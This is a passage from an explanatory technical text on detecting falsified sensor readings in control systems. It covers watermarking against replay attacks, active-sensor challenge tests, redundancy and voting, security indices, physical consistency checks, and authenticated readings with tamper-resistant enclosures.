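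A shift of 1.3 cm is less than one standard deviation of the residual, so the controller has to collect evidence over many readings. Let φ′[k] be the secret numbers from the time of the recording, and let e[k] be the mismatch that the two sets of numbers cause in the prediction. The filter carries 16 per cent of any old mismatch into the next step, as it did with the gap between old and new estimates, so

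e[k+1] = 0.16e[k] + φ[k] − φ′[k].

The two secret numbers are independent, so their difference has a variance of 2Q. The variance of e settles at 2Q/(1 − 0.16²), or about 2.05Q. Under replay, this raises the variance of the residual from 2.48 to 2.48 + 2.05Q. With Q = 1, it rises by 83 per cent to 4.54. With genuine readings it stays at 2.48, because the prediction already includes the watermark.

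The watermark makes the tank's level less steady. The controller's rule and the tank's dynamics together leave 40 per cent of each secret push after one step, 16 per cent after two, and so on. The watermark therefore adds Q/(1 − 0.16), or 1.19Q, to the variance of the level. With Q = 1, the variance rises by 72 per cent, from 1.65 to 2.84, and the standard deviation rises from 1.3 to 1.7 cm.

A simple test averages the squares of the residuals in a window of 20 residuals and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 4.67. The alarm is raised in 1 per cent of windows with genuine readings and in roughly 42 per cent of windows under replay. The second figure is approximate because successive residuals are slightly correlated under replay. Over five windows, the chance of at least one alarm is about 94 per cent under replay and about 5 per cent with genuine readings.

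This test uses only the size of the residuals, although the controller also knows the secret numbers. Under replay, the controller's prediction includes φ but the reading does not, so the residual tends to have the opposite sign to φ. The controller can multiply each residual by the secret number that preceded it and add up the products. With genuine readings, the products average zero. With the same 20 readings and 1 per cent false-alarm rate, this matching test catches about 65 per cent of replays.

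The matching test's advantage over the size test grows as the watermark gets weaker. At Q = 0.1 the watermark raises the variance of the level by only 7 per cent. The matching test then needs about 200 readings to do as well as it did with 20, because the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/Q. The size test needs about 1,400, because its number grows roughly as 1/Q². At one reading a minute, the matching test takes a little over three hours and the size test takes almost a day.

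### When the adversary can read the secret

The simulated-plant attack defeats the same watermark when the adversary sees the complete command, because the false level then responds to the secret number exactly as the real level would. An adversary who can work out −0.5x̂[k] but does not see φ[k] does much worse. The table compares the cases for Q = 1, with windows of 20 readings and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

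| Source of the readings | Variance of the residual | Caught by the size test | Caught by the matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real tank | 2.48 | 1% (false alarms) | 1% (false alarms) |
| Replay | 4.54 | 42% | 65% |
| Exact simulation that lacks the watermark | 3.64 | 18% | 66% |
| Exact simulation that receives the watermark | 2.48 | 1% | 1% |
| Genuine readings, with the effect of an added command subtracted | 2.48 | 1% | 1% |

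The watermark is random in every row, but it protects the tank only where the false readings lack its effect. This requires that the adversary cannot read the secret and does not pass on the tank's genuine response to it. Randomness is just a convenient way to produce numbers that nobody can guess. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) tested a watermark from a chaotic system, which follows fixed equations and contains no randomness. This watermark exposed replays well, but an adversary who knew the equations and the starting values could have computed it in advance. A watermark that repeats is worse, because a recording of the right length would already contain the correct response.

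It therefore matters where in the loop the number is added. If the controller adds it and sends the total over a network that the adversary is watching, the adversary can recover it immediately. If a device at the pump adds it after the command arrives, the network carries only the command, which the adversary could have calculated anyway. The detector still needs the number, so it has to be beside the pump or receive the number over a protected connection.

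An alarm from a watermark also does not identify the fault. If a pump loses power, it can't carry out the secret pushes, so genuine readings lack the expected response, just as recorded ones do. The same happens if an adversary replaces the commands sent to the plant. The alarm shows only that the readings don't reflect the controller's commands, and someone has to find out why.

### Dynamic watermarking

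An adversary who cannot see the watermark may still see its effects by reading the genuine gauge while sending false values to the controller. Each secret push changes the tank's level, though the adversary sees that change mixed with the tank's own disturbances. In *Dynamic Watermarking* (2017), Bharadwaj Satchidanandan and P. R. Kumar asked how much such an adversary could distort the readings without being detected, whatever method the adversary used to compute the false values. They assumed that the actuator had not been compromised and that its random numbers stayed private.

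The tank with a perfect gauge is enough to show how their guarantee works. Let z[k] be the level that the adversary reports. The controller calculates the disturbance that the reports imply,

n[k] = z[k+1] − 0.9z[k] − u[k],

where u[k] includes the watermark. If the reports are honest, n[k] is the real disturbance w[k]. The controller makes two checks over a long run: the mean square of n should be 1, and the average product of n and φ should be 0.

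Write n[k] = w[k] + v[k], so that v[k] is whatever the adversary has contributed.

1. The adversary sees how far the real level has moved and can subtract everything they can calculate. What remains is the sum φ[k] + w[k], and they cannot tell how much of it is watermark and how much is disturbance.
2. To pass the second check, v must be uncorrelated with φ. But the adversary can respond to φ only through the sum, and their best guess of φ is a fixed share of that sum. So v must be uncorrelated with the sum too, and therefore also with w.
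3. The mean square of n is then 1 plus the mean square of v. To pass the first check, the mean square of v must be zero.

Intuitively, the false readings must contain the whole watermark to pass the second check. The adversary can get the watermark only by copying the tank's actual movement, which also includes the tank's actual disturbance. That disturbance already accounts for all the randomness the first check allows, so the adversary can't add an invented one.

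This result covers every way of calculating the false readings, so it is much stronger than a detection rate against one kind of replay. It has three limits. It concerns averages over an unlimited time, so an attack that lasts an hour may be over before the averages reveal it. It fails if the adversary can read the watermark. And it restricts v, which is not quite the same as the error in the level. If d[k] is the gap between the reported and the real level, then v[k] = d[k+1] − 0.9d[k], so a gap that follows the plant's own dynamics leaves v at zero. In the tank, such a gap soon fades. In the unstable plant, it grew to 117 cm, and dynamic watermarking does not expose it.

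Researchers use the term "dynamic watermarking" differently. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2026) reserve it for watermarks whose strength changes during operation, and they classify Satchidanandan and Kumar's version as stationary. They also list later extensions of the original method to plants whose dynamics change over time.

### Switch the sensor's own signal off

A watermark acts on the plant through the pump. Active sensors, such as radar, can run a similar test on their own, because they send out energy and measure what returns. An ultrasonic level sensor, for example, sends a click down to the liquid and times the echo. The pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank is passive, since it only measures the pressure already there.

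*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes a test called PyCRA. The sensor switches off its outgoing signal at a random moment. The liquid cannot produce an echo without that signal, so the returning signal should stop too. If the sensor still receives a signal, someone else is sending it.

A careful adversary watches the outgoing signal and stops transmitting as soon as that signal disappears. But no transmitter can stop instantly, and PyCRA relies on this delay. In one of the paper's examples, the adversary reacts at once, but the false signal takes 2 milliseconds to fade. The sensor's own signal takes about 35 milliseconds to fade and could hide the false one. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how the sensor's signal should fade, and treats any excess as a residual.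 In the example, this residual crosses the alarm threshold as soon as the test begins.

The team built the test into a magnetic sensor like those in anti-lock brakes, which measure the speed of a toothed metal ring. A motor turned a ring from a Mazda, and a second coil acted as the adversary. The model predicted the sensor's fading signal to within about 0.005 volts. They chose brakes because a false wheel speed can make a car skid. In their simulation of a car braking on ice, false readings from one rear wheel made the car skid off the road.

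The same test can show which part of a mixed signal is genuine. In the paper's example, the true signal is at 50 cycles per second and the false one is at 120. When the sensor stops transmitting, the signal at 50 fades as the model predicts but the one at 120 does not, so the sensor can discard the false signal and keep measuring the wheel.

The adversary also has to decide when to start transmitting again. If they start while the sensor is still silent, they give themselves away. If they have a chance α of making this mistake in each test, the chance that at least one of K tests exposes them is at least

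1 − (1 − α)ᴷ.

With α at 1 per cent, 100 tests would expose them at least 63 per cent of the time. PyCRA turns its signal back on at reduced strength to make it harder for the adversary to tell the signal from noise. Shoukry and colleagues show that reducing the amplitude to a tenth makes the corresponding delay a hundred times longer.

They also claim that an adversary who accepts a mistake rate of one in a billion has only a one-in-a-billion chance of noticing the signal's return within one time step. This is too optimistic when the signal is clear. Suppose the signal returns at ten times the standard deviation of the noise, and the adversary reacts to any reading above six standard deviations. Noise alone would trigger a reaction about once in a billion samples, but the adversary would notice the real signal almost every time. The theorem behind the claim describes a limit in which the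 mistake rate shrinks while the signal's strength stays fixed, so it does not give the probability for a particular signal. The protection depends on the returning signal being weak, and a weak signal also makes the sensor's own measurements worse for a while.

### The gap between samples

The adversary's delay helps detect the attack only if the sensor takes a measurement during it. A digital sensor measures at intervals, and the clock that sets those intervals often times the switching too. If the sensor measures every millisecond and switches off just after a measurement, a false signal that disappears within 0.2 milliseconds is gone long before the next measurement. The random timing doesn't help, because the adversary only has to react to the switching, not predict it.

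In *Sampling Race* (2016), Shin, Son and colleagues described an attack that uses this gap and demonstrated it on a medical device that counts drops. Sensor designers can respond by measuring more often or by switching off the emitted signal shortly before a measurement, but the adversary can then use faster electronics. Physics does set a lower limit on the adversary's delay, as Shoukry and colleagues argue, but that limit may be far shorter than any interval an affordable sensor can manage.

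An adversary can also pick up the sensor's own ultrasonic click, delay it slightly and retransmit it, drowning out the real echo. The false echo then stops automatically whenever the clicks stop, much as a simulated tank responds automatically to the real commands. To make the level look 10 cm lower, the adversary has to make the echo arrive about 0.6 milliseconds later, so the false echo outlasts the real one by only that long.

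PyCRA was designed for adversaries who cannot touch the sensor or its wires. If someone has disconnected the sensor and is supplying numbers further along the channel, PyCRA can detect them only if they fail to imitate the silences that occur when it switches off the sensor's probe signal.

### How strong to make the watermark

A fixed watermark disturbs the plant every day, even if there is never an attack to detect. Keeping the watermark weak until something looks wrong would reduce the disturbance. Aftabi and colleagues tried raising the watermark's variance in proportion to the estimated probability of an attack, but found this slow or unreliable. While the estimate is low, the watermark is weak, and a weak watermark produces little evidence to raise the estimate.

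DynaMark uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a decision rule by trial and error. At each step, the rule sets the watermark's variance based on the current reading and the estimated probability of an attack. During training, the program gains points when that probability is close to 0 or 1, and loses points for strong watermarks and for pushing the machine off its path.

Aftabi and colleagues tested the rule on an emulator of a Siemens controller for machine tools that shape metal parts. Halfway through each run, the adversary began replaying old position readings while reversing the commands to the machine. In all 40 runs, the first alarm came one step later, and within 15 steps the estimated probability of an attack was at least 95 per cent.

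These results are hard to apply to noisier equipment. By the paper's figures, the average watermark moved the emulated machine's next reading by more than a hundred times the standard deviation of the noise. In the tank with Q = 1, the shift is about equal to that standard deviation. The results also depend on the training. When the researchers halved the maximum strength and retrained the rule, the average delay rose to about 18 steps, with a standard error of 11, so different trained versions must have behaved very differently.

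DynaMark was also tested on a real stepper motor, a type common in 3D printers. The estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples of the start of a replay. The watermark at its normal strength would not explain this speed, because its variance in normal operation peaked at about 0.009 square millivolts, which by the paper's formula raises the variance of the residual by only about a fifth. DynaMark may have strengthened the watermark as the estimated probability of an attack rose, or the recorded movement may have been out of step with the motor's current commands, which would have been visible without any watermark.

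Chen and colleagues instead set the watermark's strength in advance, for nonlinear plants, where the response to a command depends on the plant's state. In the tank, the figures 2.05Q and 1.19Q give the watermark's benefit and drawback exactly. Nonlinear plants rarely allow such exact formulas, so the method uses a lower bound on the effect that a difference between the old and new watermarks has on the residual, and an upper bound on the disturbance the watermark causes in the plant's output. An optimisation then maximises the lower bound while keeping the upper bound below a chosen limit. It can adjust the controller and the filter at the same time as the watermark.

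The researchers simulated a one-joint robot arm 1,000 times with each of two watermarks, one chaotic and one that switched at random between two values. The table gives the share of replays detected with each watermark and the average delay.

| Limit on the disturbance | Watermark | Initial design | Optimised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Chaotic | 100%, 3.8 s | 100%, 1.9 s |
| Loose | Two random values | 100%, 1.2 s | 100%, 0.7 s |
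| Strict | Chaotic | 87.4%, 10.3 s | 97.3%, 8.3 s |
| Strict | Two random values | 69.5%, 13.2 s | 99.6%, 6.0 s |

The strict limit delayed detection by several seconds even after optimisation, and the slowest detections took almost 30 seconds. The theory also requires a command to affect the reading immediately, as it did in the simulated arm. In the tank, a command affects only the next reading, so the lower bound would be zero and guarantee nothing until someone redefined the output. For linear plants with normally distributed noise, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the exact formulas can outperform their bounds.

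Both teams let the adversary alter commands on their way to the plant. Someone who can alter a command can usually read it, and could then feed the watermark into a simulation. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the adversary knows nothing about the system or the watermark, while the adversary in DynaMark replays old readings. The detection rates therefore apply to an adversary who doesn't use information they could probably get.

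### Cameras

Nobody can write down an equation that predicts every pixel of a camera image, so *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model instead. One neural network condenses each image into 64 numbers. Another takes those numbers and the robot's commands, including the secret watermark, and predicts the 64 numbers for each of the next four images. The difference between the predicted and actual numbers serves as the residual.

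The team tested this in a simulation of a robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The controller received 30 images a second. The adversary replaced the live images with a recording from another run that had started the same way, so the two looked alike when the replay began.

Without a watermark, the detector caught none of 30 replays. With one, its estimated probability of an attack crossed the alarm level after the replay began in all 30 runs. In one run it had also crossed that level beforehand, so the researchers counted 29 successes. The median delay was 1.23 seconds, or about 37 images, which is a long time for a robot moving near a person.

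An adversary could not beat this test with a recording. They would have to produce 30 images a second that responded to each secret movement, the kind of task Dennett thought would defeat the scientists. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot observe the watermark and that the arm's joint sensors give true readings. They have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

The detector also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 runs without an attack. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 8 and 39 per cent. If it is 20 per cent and one run in a thousand is under attack, only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine. The people working beside the robot would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

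## Compare with sensors the adversary does not hold

A second sensor that the adversary cannot falsify measures the real plant whatever the first sensor shows. It can therefore expose false readings that respond correctly to the controller's commands, which a watermark cannot do.

Suppose a technician fits a second gauge to the tank, with the same error variance of 1, while the controller keeps using the first. When both gauges are genuine, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 1.4 cm, so an alarm limit of 2.8 cm gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

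| Attack on the first gauge | Alarms from the residual | Alarms from comparing the gauges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| A false 5 cm, phased in slowly | 8% | 94% |
| An exact simulation | 5% | 43% |

The simulated tank and the real one receive the same commands but different random disturbances. The variance of the gap between their levels therefore grows at first and levels off after about ten steps at 2/(1 − 0.81), or about 10.5.

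### Three gauges and a vote

If two gauges disagree, the operator knows that something is wrong but not which gauge to believe. A third gauge can settle this by majority vote, but only if the operator is right about how many gauges could be false. In the table, the true level is 103 cm.

| Readings (cm) | Conclusion if at most one gauge is false | Conclusion if two could be false |
|---|---|---|
| 103, 103, 103 | The level is 103 | The level is 103 |
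| 103, 103, 90 | The level is 103 | The level is 103 or 90 |
| 103, 90, 90 | The level is 90 | The level is 103 or 90 |

In the last row, two false gauges agree and outvote the genuine one. An operator who assumes that at most one gauge is false will confidently accept 90 cm and distrust the only genuine gauge.

If an adversary holds q gauges, the operator needs at least q + 1 in total to notice the deception, since an adversary who holds all of them can make them agree. The operator needs at least 2q + 1 to recover the true level. With only 2q, half could show 103 and half 90, and the operator couldn't tell which half was false. The readings don't reveal q, so the operator has to judge it from who could get access to the gauges and how.

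Genuine gauges also disagree a little, so the operator needs a rule for combining their readings. The average works poorly because a single false gauge can move it as far as the adversary likes. If one of three gauges is false, the median can't leave the range of the two genuine readings. An adversary who always reports an extreme value can make the median the higher (or lower) of the two genuine readings every time, but even this shifts it by only 0.56 cm on average.

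### When the sensors measure different things

Most plants have sensors on many quantities instead of several copies of one sensor. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out the corresponding rule for a linear plant without noise. Their adversary holds the same q sensors throughout and can make them show anything. The controller can recover the plant's state under any such attack exactly when the plant remains observable after losing any 2q sensors. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) calls this property 2q-sparse observability.

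To see where 2q comes from, suppose two different states each fit the readings from all but at most q sensors. Then the readings from all but at most 2q sensors fit both states. Those readings can't be used to distinguish the states, so the plant is not observable from those sensors. Conversely, if only 2q sensors can be used to distinguish two states, an adversary who holds q of them can make the readings fit either state equally well.

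In the earlier example of an upper tank that drains into a lower one, suppose the operator has two gauges on the lower tank and one on the upper, and one of the three may be false. If the two lower gauges disagree, the upper gauge can't show which of them is false, because the lower tank doesn't affect the upper one. Three gauges on the lower tank and none on the upper would be enough, because each can reveal both levels over time.

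Fawzi and colleagues prove that for almost all linear plants with p sensors, the controller can correct up to the largest whole number of false sensors below p/2. "Almost all" is used in the technical sense, which can exclude plants where some influence is exactly zero by design, such as the two tanks. With two lower gauges and one upper gauge, the formula gives one correctable sensor, but the controller can't correct any.

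A local controller with genuine readings can sometimes remove the exception. If it pumps liquid out of the upper tank whenever the lower one is too full, the upper level starts to depend on the lower level. A distant control room that receives the readings over a vulnerable network can then work out both levels from any one of the three gauges, so it can correct for one false gauge. Fawzi and colleagues show that a suitable local controller can achieve this for any plant that its actuators can fully control.

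### The search for the false sensors

In principle, the controller should look for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, show that a limited search will do if the plant meets the 2q condition:

1. Leave out a group of q sensors and calculate the state from the rest, as if they were all genuine.
2. Count how many of the sensors, including those left out, disagree with this state.
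3. If q or fewer disagree, accept the state. Otherwise, try another group.

The search eventually leaves out all the false sensors and finds the true state. It can't stop at a wrong state first, because at least p − 2q sensors would then have to agree with both the wrong state and the true one, and any p − 2q sensors are enough to tell two states apart.

If four of 35 sensors may be false, there are 52,360 groups to try, compared with about 34 billion possible sets of false sensors of any size. But the number of groups rises steeply with q, the number of sensors that may be false, and no known method is fast for every large plant.

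Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut. The controller adds up how far each sensor disagrees with a state, instead of counting the sensors that disagree, and chooses the state with the smallest total. A computer can do this quickly even for many sensors. For several gauges on one tank at a single moment, the answer is the median of their readings. In general, the shortcut needs a stricter condition than the full search, because one very sensitive sensor can outweigh several others.

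They tested it in simulations of a power grid with 14 connection points and 35 sensors. It recovered the state every time when up to four sensors were false, and more than 90 per cent of the time with up to twelve. The researchers chose the false sensors at random, so the results are encouraging for random faults, but an adversary would choose the sensors most useful to the attack. They also assumed that no one would attack the only sensor that measured a generator's angle directly, because nobody could recover the state without it.

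Noise makes small falsifications hard to tell from ordinary errors. Lee and colleagues prove that if the noise has a known limit, the error in the estimated state stays below a fixed multiple of that limit, however large the false readings are. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026) proves a comparable bound for a class of nonlinear plants.

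The multiple can be large enough to make the guarantee useless. Three gauges on the lower tank protect the estimate of the upper level in theory, but a deviation in the upper level changes the lower level by only a tenth as much at each step. Even without disturbances, an estimate of the upper level from two successive readings of one lower gauge has a standard deviation of about 13 cm, whereas a gauge on the upper tank would have an error of about 1 cm. Averaging over more readings helps, but disturbances to the tanks limit how much.

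### The security index

The security index of a sensor is the smallest number of channels an adversary must hold to falsify that sensor without detection. *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to power grids, where the index counts the meters that must change together for the readings to describe a possible state of the grid.

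In the earlier triangle of three power lines, every meter has an index of 2, because changing one angle changes the flow on two lines. A second meter on the line from A to the reference point would raise the index of both meters on that line to 3. The other two meters would stay at 2, since an adversary can falsify them together by changing the angle at B. To protect the whole grid, an operator would have to put the next meter somewhere else.

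For the two tanks with one gauge each, the lower gauge has an index of 1 and the upper gauge has an index of 2. The lowest index in a plant, s, also gives the two redundancy counts. Without noise, the operator can always detect up to s − 1 false sensors and can correct any number below s/2. Three identical gauges each have an index of 3, so the operator can detect two false gauges and correct one, as in the vote.

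Milošević and colleagues define a similar index for actuators. It counts the actuators and sensors an adversary needs to misuse a given actuator while keeping every reading exactly as it would have been without the attack. Their small example has the same structure as the two tanks with a pump on the upper one.

| Equipment | What the adversary must hold to misuse the upper pump | Index |
|---|---|---|
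| Two gauges on the lower tank | The pump and both gauges | 3 |
| The same, plus a pump on the lower tank | Both pumps | 2 |
| Two gauges on the lower tank and a protected gauge on the upper | Nothing is enough | Infinite |

In the second arrangement, the adversary overfills the upper tank and uses the lower pump to remove the extra liquid as it arrives, so both gauges correctly show a steady level in the lower tank. Extra actuators make a plant easier to control and less dependent on any one pump, but they can also make an attack easier to hide.

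The index can change suddenly when the plant changes. If the operator fully protects the lower gauges, any misuse of the upper pump shows up in their readings, and the pump's index is infinite. If someone then closes the pipe between the tanks, the lower gauges no longer respond to the upper tank, and the index drops to 1.

Calculating the exact index of a large plant is as hard as searching for false sensors. Milošević and colleagues propose a robust index that depends only on which parts of the plant affect which others, and a computer can calculate it quickly. An actuator with a low value is vulnerable in every configuration of the plant. One with a high value could still be vulnerable, because an attack may need fewer channels in a particular configuration.

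### Checks through different physics

A check that relies on a different physical quantity is often more useful than another copy of the same gauge, because three pressure gauges would all give the wrong level if somebody dissolved salt in the tank. The simplest such check is a mass balance, since whatever flows in and doesn't flow out must raise the level.

Suppose the tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres, so that 20 litres raise the level by 1 cm. Each of its two flow meters has a steady calibration error with a standard deviation of 1 litre per minute. An adversary makes the level gauge hover around the mark while the real tank fills. The operator compares the change in the level reading with the change that the flow meters imply:

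mismatch = (level at end − level at start) − (inflow − outflow) × T/20,

where T is the time in minutes and the flows are in litres per minute. With genuine readings, the mismatch has a variance of 2 + 0.005T². The 2 comes from the two level readings, and the second term from the flow meters, whose steady errors add up over time. The table shows when the average mismatch reaches three standard deviations.

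| Hidden net inflow | Detection time | Rise in the real level by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 litres per minute | 4 minutes | 4 cm |
| 10 litres per minute | 9 minutes | 5 cm |
| 6 litres per minute | 20 minutes | 6 cm |
| 5 litres per minute | 32 minutes | 8 cm |
| 4 litres per minute | Never | No limit |

If the hidden change is below about 4.2 litres per minute, the possible error of the flow meters grows at least as fast as the change, so waiting longer doesn't help detect it. A thief who took 4 litres per minute could remove 5,760 litres a day. The operator can lower this limit by calibrating the flow meters against each other or by measuring the tank with a dipstick once a day.

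A mismatch doesn't show which of the three instruments is giving a false reading, and it may come from a leak instead of an attack. An adversary who falsifies the level gauge and one flow meter can also make the sums agree, so the mass balance has a security index of 2.

An inertial navigation system provides another such check in vehicles. It measures acceleration and rotation to calculate how far the vehicle has moved, without any signal from outside. A false satellite position that jumps by 500 m will immediately differ from the inertial estimate. But the inertial estimate drifts, because a constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt² after time t. With an acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the position error is about 2 m after a minute and 180 m after ten. An adversary who moves the false position slowly enough can keep the difference within this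 margin.

Many vehicles also use satellite positions to correct the inertial system. If false signals make the satellite position drift slowly, the corrections can pull the inertial position along with it, so the two still agree. For the comparison to be useful, the navigation computer has to keep a separate inertial track that recent satellite positions have not corrected.

For a motor, the electric current can serve as a check on the speed sensor. In a simple direct-current motor,

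V = RI + kω,

where V is the supply voltage, R the resistance of the windings, I the current, ω the speed and k a constant of the motor. Take a 12-volt supply, a resistance of 0.5 ohms and a k of 0.1 volts per radian per second. A current of 2 amperes then means a speed of 110 radians per second, and 6 amperes means 90. If the current rises to 6 amperes while the speed sensor still shows 110, one of the measurements is wrong or the motor has changed. Heat is an innocent explanation to rule out first. Windings that are 50 °C warmer have about 20 per cent more resistance, which would change the calculated speed from 90 to 84.

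### Are the sensors really independent?

All these counts treat each channel as a separate obstacle, but one act may falsify several. Engineers call the accidental version common-cause failure.

If each of three gauges has a 1 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are false, which defeats the vote, is about 3 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that falsifies all three together, the total rises to about 13 in 10,000. Using five gauges would hardly help, because the shared event alone would still leave the chance at 10 in 10,000.

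Even the first figure is too optimistic when there is an adversary, because someone who has learned to falsify one gauge can usually falsify every gauge of that model, as with the accelerometers that Trippel and colleagues tested.

| What the sensors share | One act that could falsify them all | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring or power supply | Interference on a common cable route or power line | Different routes and supplies |
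| Network or controller | Replacing messages at one switch, or overwriting one controller's memory | A gauge wired directly to its own alarm |
| Supplier | A malicious circuit or a flaw in the gauge's software | Different makers, after checking that they don't use the same chip |
| Calibration tool | A false reference that shifts every gauge equally | A second reference, or a dipstick |
| Physical weakness | Denser liquid, or sound at a common resonant frequency | A different measuring principle, such as ultrasound |

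Stuxnet exploited two of these: the controllers that many sensor signals passed through and, if Langner is right, the sensors' calibration.

An operator can adapt the security index by counting intrusions instead of channels. Milošević and colleagues allow something similar by letting components differ in how hard they are to attack. If two of three gauges send their readings through the same network switch, an attacker can outvote the third with one intrusion.

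Separation also has drawbacks. Foam can mislead an ultrasonic gauge but not a pressure gauge, so gauges of different types disagree more often even when there is no attack, and the operator has to accept wider alarm limits or more false alarms. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, point out that spreading a system's components over a wide area makes it more resilient to the loss of any one, but leaves more of them exposed.

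### What a proof could cover

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can control very capable AI only if computers and other critical machines carry mathematical proofs that they obey their specifications. Such machines would rely on sensors to detect tampering, so the paper lists "create provably valid sensors" as a research problem. Because someone might hack a single video camera and alter its pictures, the paper suggests comparing several sensors for consistency. It also calls for a formal way to measure and increase the reliability of their data. The eventual goal is extremely high confidence in the state of a physical system, backed by cryptographic signatures and proofs that a computer can check.

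A proof can show that a gauge's software turns every possible number from the converter into the level given by the gauge's calibration table. It can also show that a voting rule works. For the tank, if at most one of three gauges is false and the others are never wrong by more than 2 cm, then the median is within 2 cm of the true level, because it always lies within the range of two genuine readings.

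Proving the conditions after the word "if" is harder. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that a formal description of hardware is an approximation, and they list bounding its errors as a separate research problem. For tamper detection, they would like proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack. That requires a complete list of the ways the physical world can affect the device. Someone modelling a microphone before the laser experiments would probably have included sound and left out light, so a correct proof about that model would not have covered the attack.

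The paper also argues that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. Even if this is right, a property with a proof can still be violated in the real world, because the proof applies only to the system as described. With salt in the tank, the theorem about the median would still be true, but it would no longer apply to the three pressure gauges.

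## Tie the signal to the sensor and the sensor to the plant

A vote among three gauges doesn't protect the controller if someone on the network can send messages in the name of all three. Cryptography lets the controller check which device sent a reading and whether anyone has altered it since. It can't show that the device was in the tank and measuring the liquid there, so the controller also needs physical evidence of that.

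### What a signed reading proves

Much of the theory comes from Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also develops equipment for monitoring treaties. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, he writes that authentication should identify the source of a message and show that nobody has altered, repeated or delayed it on the way.

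The usual tool is a message authentication code, a number that the gauge computes from the message and a secret key K:

code = MAC(K, gauge name, message number, reading).

The controller holds the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Without the key, an adversary can only guess the code. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example with 16 bits of authentication, which a random guess passes once in 65,536 tries. At one guess a minute, a successful guess would take about 45 days on average, and the controller would reject tens of thousands of messages in the meantime. Each extra bit doubles the average time.

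With a shared key, the controller can compute valid codes too, so an adversary who breaks into the controller can forge readings. A digital signature avoids this because the gauge signs its readings with a private key that never leaves it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures.

The message number is a counter that goes up by one with each message. The controller rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted, which stops repeats but not delays. Suppose the gauge sends a reading every minute and an adversary passes on one message every 61 seconds. The numbers still arrive in order, but after a day the newest reading is almost 24 minutes old. To catch this, the controller has to compare the counter with its own clock, or send the gauge a fresh random number to include in its next message.

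### One tank reading and four attacks

The gauge in the earlier example sent a current along a wire, and a current can't carry a signature. Suppose the operator replaces it with a digital gauge that has its own converter and processor. The true level is 103 cm, and the next message is number 41,207.

| Attack | What reaches the controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution on the wire | Number 41,207, 90 cm, a guessed code | Rejected, because the code is wrong |
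| Replay | Number 31,127 from last week, with its genuine code | Rejected, because the number is too low |
| Theft of the key | Number 41,207, 90 cm, a valid code | Accepted |
| Salt in the liquid | Number 41,207, 108 cm, a valid code from the real gauge | Accepted |

The replay attacker can't renumber the old message because the code covers both the number and the reading. The thief has to block the real gauge's messages, or the controller will receive two different messages with the same number.

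In the last row, every cryptographic part works correctly. A secure processor signs whatever number the sensor delivers, and this number was false before any software ran. The same is true of the sound and radio attacks described earlier. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks*, give the general rule that cryptography can protect an exchange only if both ends can perform it. It can protect an exchange between two processors, but not one that involves a diaphragm, a push-button or a power supply.

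Even in the first two rows, the controller gets no reading. Corrupting messages can freeze the displayed level, just as blocking them can, so the controller must treat missing and rejected messages as a warning.

### Boxes that destroy their keys

*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) sets out three rules for monitoring devices such as door switches, motion detectors and cameras. The device must sign all data at the source, and every message must include a rising counter. The third rule, which is the hardest to satisfy, is that an enclosure must destroy the private key if it detects tampering.

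The simplest such enclosure is a steel box with the key stored in memory that needs constant power. Opening the lid trips a switch that cuts the power and erases the key. Banks used boxes like this to protect customers' PINs. Anderson (2001), in *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, adds that designers can fit light sensors and even seismometers to detect a burglar who gets in without opening the lid.

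In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) collected evidence that the protection often fails. Attackers routinely broke the smartcards of the time. A European government agency had described one security chip as the most secure processor on general sale. Kuhn extracted its secrets after less than three months' work in a student laboratory, with a personal computer and about $300 of other equipment. He fed the chip encrypted instructions and observed how it reacted, without needing to open it or solve its cipher.

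Cutting the power may also fail to erase a key. Anderson and Kuhn point out that low-power memory can keep its contents for many seconds without electricity, and for minutes or hours if an attacker cools it. They also heard of a US device for controlling nuclear weapons that was designed to blow itself up. In tests, chip fragments a millimetre across survived, so its programmers split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart.

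A simpler attack on the bank's box was for a service engineer to disable the switch on one visit and take the key on the next. Banks tolerated this risk because they watched the boxes and controlled the visits. Anderson and Kuhn consider the critical question to be whether an attacker can get unsupervised access, and the answer differs between a gauge inside a guarded waterworks and one on a remote pipeline.

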